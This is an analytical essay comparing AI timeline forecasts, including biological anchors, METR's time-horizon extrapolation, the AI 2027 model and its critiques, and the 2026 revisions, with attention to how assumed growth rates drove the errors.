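Anyone who publishes a date for a future AI milestone has to choose a growth rate, decide how uncertain it is, and say whether it may change before the milestone is reached. Since 2020, forecasters have largely moved from extrapolating trends in inputs, such as computing power, to extrapolating trends in measured capability. They have both overestimated and underestimated progress.

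### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when developers would have that much. Her "biological anchors" report gave a median date of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027.

In a forecast of this kind, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of compute per dollar, developers' spending and algorithmic efficiency. By the estimates given earlier, these have recently been about 0.40, 1.25 and 1.03 a year, which together multiply effective compute about 15-fold a year. Thirty years at that pace would multiply it by 10^35. A median forecast of thirty years therefore implies much slower average growth, unless the compute requirement is implausibly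 high.

It is too early to know whether the 2050 forecast is wrong, but a later model shows how much the growth rates matter. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept the brain as its anchor and added the speed-up from AI systems doing research. It originally gave 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and with the newer data the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

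An error in the estimate of how much computing human-level AI requires can matter as much as an error in the growth rate. In 1988 Moravec used the speed of the brain to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. According to Nordhaus's figures, the cost of computing fell unusually fast between the two predictions, so slower growth can't explain the thirty-year delay.

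### METR's extrapolation to month-long tasks

METR's March 2025 projection extends the time horizon directly, so it doesn't require an estimate of how much compute a given ability needs. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that the horizon would reach one working month in late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031.

They got this range by making 10,000 random changes to their analysis for each source of error, refitting the trend each time and recording when it reached 167 hours. They varied the tasks, the attempts at each task, the models in the sample, the human working times and the settings for the fitting procedure. Then they combined the results into one distribution. The limited number of tasks and attempts contributed most of the spread.

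This forecast therefore uses a distribution for the growth rate, but the distribution covers only errors in measuring a single past average, not uncertainty about which years to average. Kwa and colleagues also ran the same analysis on only the models from 2024 and 2025 and found that half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028. They had much less confidence in this version because it used only six models, and they did not combine it with the main one.

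Weighting the two versions equally would have put at least 25% of the probability in 2027 and early 2028, but the published interval left only 10% for all dates before late 2028.

No measured system has reached a one-month horizon yet, but the main version of the forecast already looks too slow. The early end of its range corresponds to a doubling about every six months. At that pace, the horizon would have risen from 56 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 8 hours in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly 40 hours that month. The 2024–2025 trend, with a doubling every 3.5 months, gives almost exactly 40 hours.

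Kwa and colleagues also discussed what could later change the growth rate, but gave no numbers. They thought more training on long sequences of actions would probably speed up growth, while limits on compute would slow it somewhat. They expected AI systems to take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons reached that range in 2026, and that year METR found faster progress at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI.

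### AI 2027's mixture of curves

The timelines model behind AI 2027, from April 2025, allows the growth rate to change. It forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning a system with which a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 80% reliability, which was 15 minutes. AI 2027 gives the doubling time in March 2025 a lognormal distribution with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. The median is a compromise between METR's doubling times of seven months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024, and a doubling time of 2.5 months on the coding test SWE-bench Verified.

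The simulation then uses the odds given in the first section to choose whether each doubling takes as long as the last, 10% less time or 10% more. Jurkovic's median requirement for a superhuman coder was a horizon of about 250 working hours, ten doublings away. Lifland's was ten working years, about 16 doublings away. The table shows how long it would take to reach each horizon if the first doubling took 4.5 months.

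| Shape | Ten doublings (Jurkovic) | 16.3 doublings (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |
| Constant doubling time | 3.8 years | 6.1 years |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 6.0 years | 14.0 years |

The model then adds a few months to make the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts a little because companies' internal AI systems are better than their public ones. Finally, it speeds up progress to account for AI systems helping with research. This applies to all three shapes, so even the "exponential" case bends upwards when plotted against calendar time.

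The required horizon is also very uncertain. Lifland's 80% range for it ran from one month to 1,200 years, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. That range spans about 14 doublings, which would take about five years at the median rate.

Both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this model, with 80% ranges of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic. A second method estimated when AI systems would match the best people on a set of machine-learning research problems, then added the estimated time needed to overcome each remaining obstacle, such as large codebases and vague instructions. After considering factors outside both models, Lifland settled on 2030 and Jurkovic on 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch settled on 2033.

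The title of *AI 2027* suggests an earlier date than these medians. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians are later because dividing by an uncertain growth rate, as explained earlier, gives the distribution a long late tail. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* lists several newspapers that compared the old most likely year with newer medians and so exaggerated how far the forecasts had moved.

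### The dispute over shrinking doublings

In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model, aimed mostly at the superexponential curve. The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, conceding several mistakes but defending the curve.

One objection is that the starting horizon doesn't affect the date at which the curve becomes infinite. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter, that date is 45 months after the start, in December 2028, whether the model starts with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds or 15 minutes. The forecasters answered that the doubling time depends on the level of capability, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the whole curve later.

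This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't address a weaker point in the April model, which treated the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time as exactly known. Lifland's 16 doublings would take 3.1 years with a 10% reduction, 4.2 years with 5%, and 2.3 years with 15%.

Titotal also thought the case for a rising rate was weak. The forecasters agreed that they had not developed it well and that the recent speed-up was not strong evidence for it, but they still thought they should have given the superexponential curve more than a 45% chance. Besides the earlier argument about infinite horizons, they reason that long tasks all depend on much the same skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. A system that improves at these skills improves on many long tasks at once, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge.

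Cotra makes a related argument that few software projects are a year long in the way that fixing one bug is an hour long, because teams can split most large projects into pieces of a few weeks. If all large projects could be fully split this way, a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. She thinks they probably can't, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

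Lifland tried to check the 10% against his own experience of coding by estimating how much harder some increases in task length are than others, before working out what his estimates implied. Comparing increases on the scale of hours with increases on the scale of weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. No single percentage fits both, and he does not regard his intuitions as strong evidence, so the weight this model gives to superexponential growth rests mainly on judgement.

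The clearest mistake was a programming error in calculating how much AI speeds up AI research. In the model, AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and, in Lifland's median case, 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway between those points, the figure should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. Fixing this error alone moved the median by nine months, without any change to the measured growth rate. All the corrections together, including some prompted by another critic, moved the median of Lifland's time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

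### The AI Futures Model

The same group replaced its model in December 2025 with one in which the time horizon depends on effective compute instead of calendar time. Each doubling of the horizon requires multiplying effective compute by a somewhat smaller factor than the doubling before it. The forecasters now draw the size of this reduction from a range with a median of 8% per doubling.

Effective compute also grows at a changing rate. The AI Futures Project expects growth in chips and research staff to slow, while AI systems that write code and choose experiments speed up algorithmic progress. Growth in the time horizon can therefore accelerate because longer tasks become relatively easier or because research goes faster, and the model represents these two effects separately.

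Its median parameters gave a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model, also with median parameters, had given January 2027 under superexponential growth. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI in research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates of the horizon's growth and other parameters | 1 year |
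| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |

The largest item combines two corrections. The old model ignored that software improvements get harder to find over time, and it assumed much more help from early AI systems than the new model does. About half of that extra help came from the programming error, and the rest came from a more optimistic formula. The group's views changed more because of better modelling than because of new evidence about AI.

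Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-authored the scenario and the model, compared how the growth rate and the shape of the curve affected his forecast for an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Switching from superexponential to constant growth moved his median five years later, to 2034. Keeping growth constant but using the faster doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. An error in the rate can therefore nearly cancel an error in the shape, so an accurate forecast of one date would not confirm either assumption.

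Kokotajlo also thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, reasoning that companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at its recent pace.

The model's results are mixed on whether growth keeps accelerating after research is fully automated. In the median case, if the only improvement is in choosing and interpreting experiments, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter instead.

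### Revisions in April and August 2026

By the end of 2025, the group had lengthened its median estimate of the current doubling time from the original model's 4.5 months to 5.5. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened it to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, citing METR's revised tasks, new models that stayed on the faster trend, and their own further analysis. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

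Assuming constant growth gives a rough estimate of how much each change moved Kokotajlo's forecast. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 shortens the wait by 27%, or about a year out of nearly four. Lowering the requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months. Together these come close to the actual change in his median, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that does not use time horizons. It extends the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If u is that factor today, U the factor for an automated coder and D the doubling time of u − 1, the wait is

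T = D·log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

They subtract 1 because a factor of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo put u at 2, U at 20 and D at 5 months, which gives a wait of 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, until May 2028.

The short distance makes this forecast less sensitive to errors in the doubling time. If each doubling takes a month longer than expected, the forecast slips by about four months, while Lifland's original path of 16 doublings would slip by 16 months. But the starting value is hard to measure. Staff at Anthropic estimated in April that AI made them 4 times as fast, while METR's study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, and METR warned that these figures were probably too low. The wait is 13 months if u is 4 and 33 months if u is 1.2.

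The growth rate of u − 1 is just as uncertain. Anthropic's surveys implied that it doubled every two months, but one unusually strong model accounted for part of the rise. Adjusting for that model gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because other researchers whose judgement he trusts thought growth was slower.

The group also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a note that existing views may have influenced the choices.

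The medians for an automated coder moved in the same direction both times:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

### The November move to 2027

METR's report on Anthropic led to a much larger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in the most aggressive of their model forecasts, Kokotajlo's.

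All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029.

They reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertain inputs. Extending staff estimates of how much AI helps them exponentially gave mid-2028. They also kept only the AI Futures Model simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in these was February 2027, and it became later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

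Filtering is a sensible way to learn from a surprise, but here it relies on the extreme runs of a model that had just failed, so the result depends heavily on assumptions that rarely mattered before. It also takes METR's central estimate as given. At the low end of METR's range, overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast, and if AI were responsible for 80% of that increase, AI alone would have made progress only about 1.24 times as fast. The authors investigated why the model had missed the speed-up but could not reach strong conclusions.

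In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people revised their forecasts too quickly, although he at first largely endorsed METR's findings. He objects mainly to METR's estimate of a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at almost every cognitive task before 2028. METR measured the automation of AI research, which does not show how easily a superhuman AI researcher could learn other work, where data may be much harder to collect. He also thinks that more compute for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration, which METR's finding about training compute does not rule out.

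*Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other forecasters who changed their views in the same weeks, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Most of them were responding to a single report whose key evidence outsiders cannot see, so their changes do not independently confirm a faster rate.

### Grading the 2025 predictions

AI 2027 contains enough numbers to compare directly with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. At that rate, one year of the scenario takes about 18 months.

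By July, with more data, they had raised it to about 0.75, and in August they gave a range of 0.7 to 0.9. The result also depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging over categories of predictions gave 0.58 to 0.66, while averaging over individual predictions gave 0.75, with a median of 0.84.

The overall figure hides large differences between measures:

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
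|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon | A typical run of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The time horizon was on schedule compared with the model itself. However, the group had also published a graph with a faster curve that contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve predicted. The forecast therefore looks either successful or clearly wrong, depending on which curve is used.

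AI's contribution to research shifted even more sharply relative to the scenario. In February it was one of the measures furthest behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that it was five months ahead. Poor measurement probably explains as much of this change as actual acceleration does.

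The scenario also depicted faster progress than its authors' median forecasts, so a pace below 1 is less of a failure than it sounds. But the authors chose the measures and graded themselves, so a contest with outside participants is a useful check.

### A survey with resolved questions

The AI 2025 forecasting survey asked people to predict benchmark scores, company revenues and other figures for the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when the best result was 81%. Respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about twice what they predicted. The AI Futures Project reports that revenue at such companies grows about 4.1-fold a year, so the revenue forecast was off by about six months of growth.

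The respondents erred in opposite directions, so it is hard to conclude that they had the growth rate of AI progress wrong. SWE-bench scores were already close to the top of the scale, where a few unusually hard or faulty tasks can hold back a score while ability keeps rising. Revenue depends on prices and customers as well as capability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* advises forecasters as a group not to revise their views much in response to the overshoot.

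It also found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. Someone can expect rapid benchmark gains and still think that benchmarks reveal little about distant milestones, so the two forecasts need not be linked. Where they are, a year of benchmark results tests the early part of a long-range forecast, but not the rest.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

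On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Extrapolating METR's long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

Seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, she called the forecast much too conservative. She no longer found it plausible that after ten more months AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. She now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours by then, if anyone could still measure it.

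When she made her original forecast, the record was 4.8 hours, set by Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. Reaching 15 hours by the end of 2026, the low end of her range, would take a doubling every 8 months. Reaching 24 hours would take a doubling every 5.7 months, and reaching 40, the high end, would take one every 4.3 months. Even the high end assumed growth no faster than the 131-day (4.3-month) doubling time for models since 2023 that METR published two weeks after her forecast. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours by September.

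The revised guess may be slightly too high, because another doubling by the end of December would only take the record from 40 hours to about 80. Both of her forecasts started from nearly the right level, so they differ mostly because they assume different growth rates.

### Rate, change of rate or measure

The table compares the doubling times in these forecasts with METR's November 2026 figure of 3.6 months. Cotra gave her forecast in hours, so the table shows the doubling times it implies.

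| Forecast | Central doubling time | Stated range | Includes 3.6 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 7 months | 5.6 to 8.2 months (95%) | No |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months (80%) | Yes |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 8.0 months (60%) | No |

Kwa and colleagues and Cotra both relied on the long-run average, although a faster recent trend was already visible in the data. They had a reason to, since the recent trend was based on few models. AI 2027 used the same data but allowed for either trend to continue, so its range was wider and its central estimate more accurate. When its forecasters lengthened their estimate of the doubling time to 5.5 months at the end of 2025, they moved away from the rate that METR later measured.

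A change in the measure could explain part of the miss, because METR tested GPT-6 Astra on a new set of longer tasks. If the new tasks doubled its measured horizon relative to the old ones, correcting for that would mean the record has doubled about every five months since Opus 4.5. That rate is well within Cotra's range but still faster than any in METR's.

The errors in the AI 2027 model and its successor came mostly from how they represented changes in the growth rate over time. The original model included too much help from AI in its early years, partly because of the programming error, while the successor included too little if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right. The speed-up in late 2026 could not have been predicted from the measured doubling time alone.

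These misses are too few and too closely related to test the ranges properly. Outcomes should exceed a good forecaster's 80th percentile one time in five, so Cotra's result alone would not be surprising. The same faster growth also made METR's projection miss, so the two misses are little more evidence than one. The AI Futures Model's probability of less than 4% is stronger evidence that a range was too narrow, but it depends on an acceleration that METR could estimate only roughly.

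A wide range of dates can still leave little room for error on the early side. In August 2026 Lifland's 80% range for an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The late end was four decades after his median, but the early end was only two and a half years before it. By November his forecast had moved earlier, and he thought that a more advanced milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, would probably arrive by the end of 2027.
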